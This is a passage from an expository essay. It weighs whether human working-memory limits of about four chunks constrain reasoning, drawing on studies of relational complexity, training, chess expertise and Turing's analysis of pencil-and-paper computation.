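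Cowan had noticed something similar in his own data. When he gave people credit for the right digits in any order, adults scored over 90% on lists of four to six digits, and the number they recalled no longer stayed constant at about 3.5. Guessing is easier under that rule, because each digit could appear only once in a list. But Cowan suggested that the limit might apply to the link between a digit and its position. If so, holding items and relating them differ less than they seem to, because even remembering a list in order depends on relating each item to its place.

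For words, interference explains the widest range of results, though it has difficulties and the resource account is still possible. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) tested how well 181 people could remember up to four sets of items at once, usually of different kinds, as someone does when putting together a desk from boards, knobs, bolts and washers. People recalled more in total from several sets than the usual limit for a single set would allow. This is a problem for the idea that working memory is four identical boxes that can hold anything. Interference is a natural explanation, since colours are less likely to disturb letters than other letters are. But people might also be moving one set into long-term memory while they study the next.

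The first premise does not depend on which account is right, because on every account people can reliably use only a few items at a time. Which account is right matters more for whether other minds could avoid the limit, since extra storage would presumably fix a shortage of slots but not interference between similar items.

### From storing items to relating them

Adding 79 and 86 mentally requires both storing numbers and combining them. The person works out that 9 and 6 make 15, then has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens. Remembering the 5 is storage, whereas working out the 15 means considering the 9 and the 6 together, because the answer depends on both. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that this second kind of work has a limit that psychologists cannot measure by counting stored items.

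The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" illustrates the limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once. It has only nine words, and most people could repeat it after reading it twice, but it is much harder to say who met whom. The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. A reader has to match three people with three verbs, and cannot be sure of any match until the others are in place.

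Halford and his co-authors measure this kind of difficulty by *relational complexity*, the number of variables that a person must relate in a single step. The following examples go up to four:

| Variables | Example | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 is odd | the number |
| Two | a whale is bigger than a dolphin | the larger animal and the smaller one |
| Three | 2 + 3 = 5 | the two numbers added and their sum |
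| Four | 2/3 = 6/9, a proportion (*a*/*b* = *c*/*d*) | all four numbers |

A person needs all four numbers in the proportion to tell whether the equation is true. Changing the 9 to 12, for example, makes the equation false even though the other three numbers stay the same.

A task's relational complexity is that of its most complex step, assuming that the person uses the easiest method available to people. A long task can therefore have low relational complexity. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but each only adds one to the total. Multiplying 347 by 286 mentally also has low relational complexity, and is hard mainly because of how much the person has to store.

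Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can handle about one four-variable relation at a time. They call this a soft limit and describe two ways people handle more complicated problems. People can split a problem into parts and solve them one after another. To check whether 2/3 equals 6/9, for example, they can convert first one fraction and then the other to a decimal, and compare the results. People can also treat several variables as one. A driver who thinks of speed as a single number does not have to think about distance and time separately. But that number leaves out the distance and time it was calculated from, so the driver has to consider them again to work out how much later a slower car would arrive.

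These two methods make the theory hard to test. If someone solves a problem with seven variables, the theory's defenders can say that the person must have split the problem up or combined some of the variables. Without separate evidence of how the person solved it, no success could count against the theory. A fair test therefore needs problems that people cannot easily break into parts.

The limit also applies only to deliberate reasoning, language comprehension and similar processes. Halford and his co-authors accept that vision has a much higher capacity, but it works on particular kinds of input and people cannot reprogram it by thinking. People can recognise a friend's face from the arrangement of dozens of features, but they cannot use the same ability to see how a dozen economic variables affect one another.

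### The experiment with four and five variables

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tried to provide such a test in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. For example, people may prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and the preference may be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference between the flavours also depends on whether the cakes are iced, the interaction is three-way. Each further variable changes the effect of all the others, so nobody can describe the full pattern one variable at a time.

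The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting this sort of data. They saw bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics, along with a written description, and had to choose the wording that matched the graph. Each variable had two values, such as fresh or frozen.

The following problem is similar, with numbers in place of bars. People have rated sixteen kinds of cake out of ten.

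| | Chocolate, fresh | Chocolate, frozen | Carrot, fresh | Carrot, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, iced | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Rich, plain | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Low-fat, iced | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Low-fat, plain | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. This preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, and the increase from chocolate to carrot is greater if the cakes are iced than if they are plain. Does icing change that increase more for rich cakes or for low-fat cakes?

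The answer is low-fat. For rich iced cakes, the preference for fresh is 2 points with chocolate and 6 with carrot, an increase of 4. For rich plain cakes, it goes from 1 to 3, an increase of 2. Icing therefore adds 2 points to the increase. For low-fat cakes, the increase is 4 with icing and 1 without, so icing adds 3. The calculation needs only subtraction, and a reader who writes down each result will find it easy. Most readers who try it in their heads will probably lose track of which two quantities they just compared.

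Halford and his co-authors found that accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On a five-way interaction, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell as the problems became more complex. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the study, describes four variables as difficult and five as "nearly impossible". Participants complained of losing track of the information.

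The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that problems with more complex interactions are harder only because their graphs have more bars and need longer descriptions. They compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems, which together have the same number of bars and about the same amount of text. The four-way problem was still harder. Unfamiliarity is not a good explanation either, because the participants had worked with such data before.

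By the 1998 method, a four-way interaction relates five variables, which here are the four properties of the cakes and the ratings. But the descriptions encouraged people to think of the difference between fresh and frozen as one quantity, a preference, which combines freshness with the ratings and reduces the total to four. The count of four is right only if participants combined those two variables and no others, which is plausible given the wording but hard to confirm.

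The wording may also have caused some of the difficulty. A four-way interaction is a difference between differences between differences, and the sentence about the boy, the girl and the man suggests that people find such nesting hard in itself. A task that related five variables without nested descriptions might give a different result. The experiment is good evidence that people quickly reach a limit when relating several variables at once, but weaker evidence that the limit is exactly four in every kind of reasoning.

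According to a statement from Halford's employer, the University of Queensland (2005), a worker with too many variables to consider may simplify the task by leaving some out, and so make the wrong decision. This is most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way.

### Two limits of about four

Adults can hold about four chunks in mind and relate about four variables, so the two limits may be the same. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) suggest in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* that working memory and reasoning share related limits, with a limit on the number of items a person can keep active in working memory and on the number of relations between items in reasoning.

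The proposal that one limit governs both holding and relating quantities makes sense, because a person cannot relate quantities that are no longer in mind. But two experiments can give the same small number for unrelated reasons, and Miller's warning about this applies to fours as much as to sevens. The evidence would be stronger if people who can hold more could also relate more, and if both abilities had a common source. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015) provides some support, as it suggests that genes which affect how well people process relations also affect working memory and reasoning. But those genes might act on something more general, such as the brain's overall efficiency, so this does not show that there is only one limit.

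### How far people differ

People vary widely around the average of four. In Cowan's experiment with ignored digits, the 35 adults remembered between about two and almost six digits. The highest scorer did not appear to be cheating by listening, since that person remembered no more from longer lists than from shorter ones. Luck and Vogel's participants remembered between 2.2 and 4.7 coloured squares. A graduate student who spent months doing tests of this kind reached about six, although it is unclear whether the student's capacity had grown or only their skill at the tests.

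These samples are too small to show how high the most exceptional people might score. The adults in Cowan's experiment had a standard deviation of 0.94 digits. If scores followed a bell curve, about one adult in a thousand would remember more than 6.4 digits, and one in a million more than about 8. These estimates are not very reliable, because they extrapolate far beyond 35 results and part of the measured spread must be due to chance. But the data do not rule out a few people with twice the average capacity.

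Psychologists know even less about the most capable reasoners. Cowan's figures come mostly from ordinary adults, and Sperling's few participants, who were highly trained at his task, scored between about 3.5 and 4.5. The 30 people in the 2005 experiment were probably better than average at abstract reasoning, but the researchers chose them because they could read graphs of interactions, not because they were outstanding mathematicians or physicists. A group can also score at chance on five-way problems even if one or two members can solve them. Someone like Einstein might have been able to relate five or six variables where most academics can manage four. That is still only a few, so the premise would hold, but no experiment described here has tested such a person.

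## Whether holding more means reasoning better

The second premise of the working-memory argument is that a small working memory holds back even the best reasoners. Nobody can test this by adding ten chunks to a person's working memory, so psychologists have mostly compared people to see whether those who can hold more also reason better. They do, but researchers disagree about how strong the connection is and whether the larger capacity causes the better reasoning.

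### How closely the two abilities go together

The debate grew quickly after Kyllonen and Christal (1990) published *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, whose title states their conclusion as a question. They tested four groups of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people on various kinds of reasoning, and on memory tasks that involved working on items as well as storing them. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* gives an example in which a person sees the letters H, N and C, followed by the instruction "add 4". Moving each letter four places along the alphabet gives L, R and G. Each step is easy, but the person must remember the L while working out the R, and both while working out the G.

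The correlation between working memory and reasoning was between 0.80 and 0.90. At a correlation of 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and at 1 it predicts the other perfectly. The square of the correlation, called the *shared variance*, is the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that the other can account for. Here it was between 64% and 81%.

Part of this agreement may come from the choice of tests. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, point out that one reasoning test asked how long Pat's average working day was if Pat worked 16½ hours over five days. One memory task asked for A and B, given that A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8. Being good at arithmetic helps with both.

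Fifteen years later, *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined results from 86 samples and found an average correlation of only 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Two groups of psychologists replied the same year. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway found a typical correlation of 0.72 across 14 data sets on fluid intelligence, with individual results ranging from 0.41 to 1.00. Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data, corrected what they considered mistakes in the method, and got 0.85.

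| Analysis | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal (1990) | 0.80 to 0.90 | 64% to 81% |
| Ackerman and colleagues (2005) | 0.48 | 23% |
| Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005) | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer and colleagues (2005) | 0.85 | 72% |

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers correlated different things. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests. The higher figures come from correlations between *latent factors*, statistical estimates of what several tests have in common. Suppose the two underlying abilities correlate at 0.85, but each accounts for only 60% of the differences in scores on any one test of it. The other 40% reflects something specific to that test, such as skill with numbers. One memory test and one reasoning test would then correlate at 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, close to Ackerman's average.

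The latent factors are the better guide here because the second premise is about working memory itself, not skill at a particular test. In *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, Conway, Getz and colleagues conclude from the two replies that working memory accounts for at least half of the differences in fluid intelligence.

But these estimates may be too high. Someone who is bored or anxious during testing will probably do badly on both kinds of test, which makes the abilities look more closely connected than they are. In one study that Chuderski (2022) describes in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.74 when researchers controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. That reduces the shared variance from 88% to 55%.

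Time limits make an even bigger difference. The results of two intelligence tests shared 100% of their variance with working memory when people had very little time, but only 36% when they had virtually unlimited time. Chuderski thinks short time limits leave out the slower parts of reasoning, such as looking for counterexamples and checking a solution. People in a hurry also rarely attempt the hardest problems.

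This is a problem for the second premise. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, with no time limit. If working memory matters less when people have more time, it may matter least for the work that earns people a reputation for genius. But 36% is still a strong connection, and "unlimited time" in a laboratory means a few hours at most. A problem that takes years may also have more parts to relate than any matrix puzzle.

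### Storage, attention or relations

Some memory tests predict reasoning much better than others. Repeating the digits 5, 8, 2, 6 requires only storing them, but repeating them backwards also requires rearranging them. Hagemann and colleagues report that the backward version is almost twice as closely tied to intelligence as the forward version.

Conway and colleagues describe a similar result from Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter, who gave people two tests. In one, they heard a list of words and repeated it. In the other, they read sentences aloud and then recalled the last word of each. Scores on the word list correlated at 0.35 with scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, while scores on the sentence test correlated at 0.59. The variance shared with SAT scores was therefore 12% for the word list and 35% for the sentence test. Reading ability does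 not explain all of this difference, because a later version that replaced the sentences with arithmetic also predicted SAT scores better than a simple list did.

Simple storage can even be very poor without much effect on reasoning. Some patients with brain damage could repeat back only two digits but managed fairly normally on a wide range of complex tasks. They may have lost only their memory for spoken items and kept the rest of working memory. Even so, their performance is hard to explain if the number of items a person can store is what limits thought.

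Randall Engle, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that control of attention is what matters. The review *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (2026) divides this control into three parts: keeping a goal in mind, resisting interference, and letting go of information that is out of date. Someone solving a matrix puzzle needs all three. For example, a solver who has spent an hour looking for rules about shape may keep looking for them when the next puzzle depends on shading. Burgoyne (2025), a paper from Engle's laboratory, describes attention control as a bottleneck that affects reasoning, memory and speed. On this account, capacity and reasoning go together because both depend on attention.

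*Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence* (Oberauer, Süß and colleagues, 2008) favours a different explanation, that working memory is a system for linking items into relations and people reason well if they can build and keep those links. This is close to Halford's idea of relational complexity, and it would explain why his four-variable problems were so hard even for people who were used to them.

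Both explanations may be partly right. In *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together but Not Alone*, Li and Birney (2026) separately varied how much information people had to relate and how much they had to control their attention. Their main study had 146 participants, and they concluded that fluid intelligence depends on the two in combination.

The working-memory argument fits Oberauer's account best, because on that account a mind that could link more items would reason better. If Engle is right, a mind that could hold fifty items but controlled its attention poorly might reason no better than a person. Machines might still control attention better than people do, but that is a different argument and would need its own evidence.

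### Which causes which

Good reasoners may also do better on memory tests because they reason well. A quick thinker asked to remember the letters T, R, E and H, for example, might notice that they rearrange into "three" without its last letter. Chuderski argues that many working-memory tasks are about as complicated as some reasoning tests, so there is little reason to assume that the memory tasks measure the simpler and more basic ability.

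Even if limited capacity causes people to fail reasoning questions, working memory need not matter more for the questions that require them to hold more, so comparing individual test questions doesn't settle whether capacity limits reasoning. In *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated three models in which capacity does limit reasoning. They could get almost any pattern of correlations, including ones in which working memory mattered less for the more demanding questions. This makes sense at the extremes, because people who can hold three chunks and people who can hold five would both fail a question that needs eight.

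The same point applies to the second premise as a whole, because it is about a limit that all people share, while correlations measure how much *differences* in capacity matter. If every adult could hold exactly four chunks, capacity would not correlate with anything, but it might still limit everyone's reasoning. A weak correlation would therefore not refute the premise, and a strong one would support it only if greater capacity causes better reasoning.

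Experimenters cannot enlarge a person's working memory, but they can fill some of it with another task. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, who developed the most influential theory of working memory in the 1970s, asked people whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" were true of a pair of letters such as AB (this one is). While answering, participants had to keep saying "the", count repeatedly from one to six, or repeat a random six-digit number. The more complicated the speech, the longer they took to answer. But Baddeley and Hitch described the disruption as "far from massive", even when people were repeating nearly as many digits as they could remember.

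Hagemann and colleagues did something similar with a difficult set of matrix puzzles. Sixty people solved them while doing one of four other tasks, each designed to occupy a particular part of working memory. Occupying the *central executive*, Baddeley's name for the part that directs attention, lowered puzzle scores and accounted for 15% of the variance. In a second study, they used the same tasks to disrupt tests of working memory, and the disruption accounted for 40% of the variance.

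This experiment is better evidence of causation than any correlation, and it counts against the strongest claims about working memory. If reasoning were little more than working memory, the extra tasks should have disrupted both about equally. The sample was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The experiment also shows only what happens when people have less working memory than usual. Having less could impair reasoning even if having more would not improve it. To find out whether more would help, researchers would need a way to increase people's capacity.

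### Attempts to train working memory

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues seemed to have found one. Their participants practised a task called the *dual n-back*, in which a square moves around a screen while a voice reads out letters. If *n* is 2, the person has to signal whenever the square's position or the letter is the same as it was two steps earlier. The program made the task harder as people improved. Four groups practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days.

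The trained groups did better on matrix puzzles afterwards than people who had not trained, and those who trained for longer gained more. Training accounted for 7% of the variance in the puzzle scores. Trained people could also repeat more digits, but they did not improve at the harder memory task of reading sentences and recalling words from them. The comparison groups had waited between the tests without training, so the trained groups may have tried harder because they expected to improve.

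Later experiments gave the comparison groups something to do. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, one group practised the dual n-back at a fixed difficulty while another practised the version that got harder. After 20 days, the second group had improved by 44% at the dual n-back, but training had no effect on the matrix puzzles or on a separate test of working memory. In 2013, Thomas Redick and his colleagues compared 20 sessions of dual n-back training with 20 sessions of searching for objects on a screen. They found no significant benefit for reasoning, and the memory-training group got slightly worse on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence.

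Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 studies in 2016. They measured each benefit in standard deviations, which compare the size of a gain with the usual differences between people.

- On the tasks that people had practised, or very similar ones, training raised scores by about 0.8. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 79th.
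- On other tests of working memory, the gain was about 0.3, enough to reach the 62nd percentile.
- On tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic, it was less than 0.1.

Some programmes that trained people on many different tasks had more promising early results. Others showed no sizeable benefit for untrained abilities, even after five weeks of extensive practice. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working-memory training, at least in the amounts researchers have tried, does not raise intelligence.

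This is strong evidence against the second premise only if the training increased capacity. Similarly, a trial of a drug that fails to lower blood pressure cannot show whether lower blood pressure would prevent strokes. Most of what people gained was skill at the particular task, and even the gain of 0.3 on other memory tests may come from tricks that also work on those tests.

Suppose instead that the gain of 0.3 was a real increase in capacity, and that the whole correlation of 0.72 comes from capacity causing better reasoning. Reasoning should then have improved by 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.2. It improved by less than half that. So either the training increased capacity by less than the memory tests suggest, or capacity has less effect on reasoning than the correlation suggests. The data fit both explanations, and the predicted improvement is small enough that a single experiment could easily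 miss it.

### Chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are a hard case for the second premise because one of them seemed to have a better working memory than people. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, describes Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared in different places on a touchscreen, and white squares covered them after a fraction of a second. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals were visible for only 0.21 seconds, he was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

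If Ayumu could really hold more than the students, then holding more is not enough for better reasoning. But he had practised far more than they had, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task became as accurate as he was. The task also mainly tests how much someone can take in at a glance, and it requires them to relate the numbers only by putting them in order.

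The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2008 that chimpanzees can work with only two or possibly three concepts at a time. Some of his evidence comes from nut cracking, which requires a chimpanzee to bring together a nut, a stone to put it on and another stone to hit it with. Some wild adults never learn to do this. If Read is right, people can work with only one or two more concepts than chimpanzees, about four in total, yet they reason far better.

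Working-memory capacity may account for only a small part of the difference between chimpanzees and people, because human brains are also about three times as large and people have language. This comparison therefore may not show that another few items would bring another improvement of the same size. Read's estimate also relies partly on what chimpanzees fail to do. It would be circular to infer a small working memory from their trouble with nuts and then use it to explain that trouble.

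### Exceptional people

The premise is about the best reasoners, and there is very little direct evidence about them. In 2012, Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach gave a standard intelligence test to eight child prodigies in fields such as music and mathematics. Their overall scores varied widely and some were only moderately high, but all eight scored at about the 99th percentile or above for working memory. This result fits the second premise if prodigies do so well because the usual limit restricts them less. But the sample was very small, and the test compared them with other children and did not measure how many chunks they could hold.

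Exceptional ability may also improve memory for familiar material without increasing general capacity. Veronica Dark and Camilla Benbow reported in 1991 that mathematically gifted teenagers were especially good at remembering digits and locations, while verbally gifted teenagers were especially good at remembering words. A larger general working memory should have helped both groups with every kind of material.

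It is also possible that working memory matters a great deal up to some level, and that beyond it other things, such as knowledge, persistence or a good choice of problem, determine who makes discoveries. Correlations across the whole population would hardly reveal this, because so few people in the samples are near the top.

### From six chunks to fifty

Even if researchers knew exactly how well people who can hold three, four, five or six chunks in working memory reason, they would still have to guess how well a mind that could hold fifty would. The table below shows three invented rules relating the number of chunks to a reasoning score.

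| Rule | 3 chunks | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra chunk adds one point | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| The score doubles with every three extra chunks | 3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 9.5 | about 156,000 |
| The score rises and then levels off at 9 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

Between three and six chunks, the three rules never differ by more than about a quarter of a point. Tests of reasoning are far too imprecise to detect that, so all three would fit the evidence from people equally well. They also roughly agree about a mind that holds eight chunks. At fifty, one rule predicts a mind not much better than the best people, and another predicts one that is thousands of times better, though a score that high may not mean anything.

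The gains from holding more in mind could be steep or shallow. Four items form 6 pairs, while fifty form 1,225, so a mind with room for fifty could notice connections between items that a person would never hold in mind together. But most of those pairs would have nothing interesting in common, and the mind would need a way to find the few that mattered. The extra room helps only with problems that have many parts and can't be solved a few parts at a time.

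## Getting round the limit with practice, notes and time

The third premise of the working-memory argument is that practice, notes and time do not remove the limit on reasoning. It is the most disputed of the four premises because everyday life seems full of counterexamples. People who cannot multiply 347 by 286 in their heads can do it on paper, and an experienced accountant can make sense of a balance sheet that baffles a beginner. Practice at memory tasks does little to improve general reasoning, but people may not need a larger working memory if they can learn to use the one they have better.

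### A student who could repeat eighty digits

In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson paid an undergraduate, Steve Faloon, to practise repeating digits. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes his training under the initials S.F. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a success and one digit shorter after a failure. He practised for more than 250 hours over two years and went from 7 digits to about 80.

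For the first few days S.F. silently repeated the digits, as most people do, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his score jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had begun to treat the digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages and dates for digits that could not be times. He remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6, and 1943 as a year near the end of the Second World War. Another participant, who never found a system of this kind, hardly improved and left after a couple of weeks.

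Chase and Ericsson tested whether the running times were responsible. They first gave S.F. lists that he could not read as times. He initially did almost as badly as a beginner, but he soon adapted, for instance by turning 564 into 6:04 and remembering that he had changed it. A few days later they gave him lists made up entirely of possible times, and his average rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5.

He was storing the digits in long-term memory. At the start of the training he could remember almost nothing from a session afterward, but by the end he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard in the past hour. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating a list, he lost little except the last few digits, which he had been rehearsing. When the researchers stopped him at random points in a list and asked what he was thinking about, he had in mind only the latest one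 to three digits and the group just before them, which he was still turning into a time.

S.F.'s working memory seems not to have grown. He put three or four digits in a group and never more than five. He had trouble keeping five groups in order, so he arranged them in clusters of no more than four and then grouped the clusters in turn. After three months of practice with digits, he could still repeat only about six consonants. These ordinary limits suggest that he had the usual capacity and had learned to work within it by grouping digits at several levels.

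In a later paper, Chase and Ericsson proposed instead that working memory does expand with skill, because an expert can label items in long-term memory and retrieve them fast enough to think with them. They drew on studies of an expert at mental calculation, a waiter who used memory techniques, and S.F. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch developed the idea further. As Charness summarises their theory, experts keep a few cues in ordinary working memory that give quick access to a much larger store of knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what to call working memory. Either way, the gain applies only to the kind of material the expert has practised with.

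The abstract of *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), the first report on S.F., concludes that there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". Later memory experts have supported this for digits. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world class memorist* (2017) describes one who outdid earlier record holders by using well-known techniques and grouping digits in fours. But repeating digits requires no reasoning about them, so a person could know eighty digits by heart without noticing that every tenth one was the sum of the two before it.

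### Chess positions, real and random

Chess players use what they remember to solve problems, so they are a better test of whether practice can get round the limit in reasoning. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, compared a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up from memory. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four.

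The researchers then took positions from real games and moved the pieces to random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon thought that he recognised familiar arrangements, such as a king sheltering behind a row of pawns, and that each arrangement took up one place in his working memory. Five places with four or five pieces in each would hold 20 pieces or more. The master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" to him.

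The famous result for random boards was slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. In the 1973 experiment, the weakest players did better. The advantage of skill is small on random boards. A gain of 400 Elo points, roughly the difference between a decent club player and a very strong one, is worth about one extra piece on a random board and about five on a real one. Gobet and Simon explain that a few familiar arrangements turn up by chance among scattered pieces, and masters know more arrangements to look for. Their computer simulation of a player behaved the same way.

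Other kinds of expert also keep a small advantage. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies of musicians, programmers, athletes and others remembering scrambled material from their own field. Expertise correlated with memory at 0.41, or at 0.29 after adjusting for weak results that researchers never published. Both figures are well below what one would expect if practice had enlarged these people's working memory for anything in their field.

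Chess also shows how chunks improve reasoning. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters look at about as many possible moves as weaker players do, or perhaps fewer, but better ones. Masters have learned which moves tend to work in each familiar arrangement of pieces. They did much of the reasoning years earlier, during practice, and can now use the results.

### What chunking can do for a new problem

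A scientist working on an unsolved problem has no ready-made chunks for the new parts, but usually most of the problem is not new. A physicist who already thinks of "momentum" as one thing has several places in working memory free for the rest of the problem. With enough time, people can also learn new chunks and combine them into larger ones. Four groups of four groups of four items make 64 items, and another level brings the total to 256. A mechanic who understands how a car works never has to think about thousands of parts at once, because they can treat the engine as one thing when thinking about the whole car and break it into several parts when thinking about the engine.

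Chunking is a powerful way round the limit, and it probably explains how people with a capacity of about four chunks came to understand atoms and economies. It works only if the problem divides into parts that a person can study more or less separately. Someone has to work out each chunk before using it, and the ordinary limit applies while they do. A chunk also hides its details, as a speed hides the distance and time it was calculated from, so six chunks are little help if the answer depends on one detail from each.

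Practice therefore removes the limit for familiar problems and eases it for new ones with familiar parts. It helps least with problems in which many parts matter only in combination, and for those a person would need notes.

### Turing's clerk

The best argument that notes can remove the restraint comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which analyses how a person calculates with pencil and paper. Turing assumed that the person could take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and could have only a limited number of "states of mind". To illustrate the first limit, he imagined a mathematical paper so long that it contained a Theorem 157767733443477. A reader who saw a reference to this theorem could not recognise the number at sight, and would have to compare it with the original figure by figure, perhaps ticking off each one in pencil.

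Turing divided the clerk's work into steps so simple that it was hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step, the clerk looks at a few squares on the paper and either changes one symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square. The clerk's current state of mind and the symbols in view fully determine this action and the next state of mind. Multiplication on paper works the same way. To multiply 347 by 6, a person needs to deal with only one digit and one carried number at a time.

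A person doing a calculation can even write down their state of mind. Turing imagined a clerk who does one step, writes a note explaining how to continue, and then goes away and forgets everything. The note tells the clerk how to do one more step and write the next note, so the clerk never has to remember anything between steps. Turing's machine designs also reserved every other square of the tape for rough notes to "assist the memory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

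The reply to the working-memory argument depends on the claim that a clerk with enough paper and time can compute anything a machine can. Turing wanted to show the converse, that a machine could compute anything a clerk could. The first claim is easier to establish, because a Turing machine follows a finite table of simple instructions that a person can also follow.

If minds are physical processes, a Turing machine could presumably simulate them, so a patient clerk could work through the thoughts of any mind, including that of a machine far more intelligent than any person. A post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, accepts this and gives a rough guess that a person with pencil and paper would run an AI program about a quadrillion times more slowly than a computer. At that rate, one second of the AI's thinking would take the clerk about 32 million years.

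### From computing to understanding

The universality thesis goes further than Turing did, because it says that people with enough time and external memory could *understand* anything that any mind can, not only compute it. The physicist David Deutsch argues for it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". He thinks other minds could differ from ours in speed and memory, but not in which explanations they could reach. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view. Both compare people with computers. A pocket calculator can do only certain calculations, but once a machine can run any program, a bigger machine can only finish sooner and handle more data.

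François Chollet relies on a less ambitious version of this argument. Towell quotes him as saying that the advantages of machines are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". A person can use a calculator for speed and a database for perfect recall. That would leave only the intelligence people supply themselves, which Chollet compares to a ball that is already almost perfectly round.

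But the clerk doesn't have to understand what the calculation is about. Suppose someone who has never played chess carries out a strong chess program's calculations by hand. Given centuries, this person could beat a world champion without knowing why any of the moves were good. The philosopher John Searle made the same point with his *Chinese room*, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything either, which is more controversial. Defenders of the universality thesis don't have to settle that question, but they do have to explain how the clerk gets from following the steps to understanding them.

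Its defenders can answer that the clerk has unlimited time to study the calculation, look for patterns and sum them up in ideas small enough to grasp. This would work for many calculations, but it would fail for one with no shorter summary, where the only way to explain the result is to go through all million steps again. But even then, a larger mind might not have a deeper explanation either. It might only be able to keep more of the steps in view.

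It is also unclear where universality begins. Few people would claim that someone with an IQ of 70 could work out quantum mechanics given a laptop and unlimited time. If universality begins at an IQ of 100, say, someone at 95 could never understand some ideas that someone at 105 eventually would, and it is hard to see why so small a difference should matter so much. But if there is no sharp line, universality comes in degrees, and some other mind could have more of it than the most capable human.

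Computers do have a sharp line of this kind, so the idea is not absurd. But some extremely simple machines are above it, and an ant's brain might be too, with enough memory attached. Defenders of the thesis usually say that the ant does not count because nobody could teach it to use this ability. That is reasonable, but it changes the test from what a brain could compute to what its owner could learn, and people differ a great deal in what they can learn. Defenders could also say that people with low IQs lack only patience and good teaching, but no experiment has run long enough to test this.

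### Ideas that might be closed to people

The American linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which may be permanently beyond them. He compares people with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one whose right turns depend on prime numbers, because a rat cannot form the idea of a prime number however long it spends in the maze. Humans are also animals with a particular kind of brain, and Chomsky sees no reason to think that this brain can form every idea needed to explain the world.

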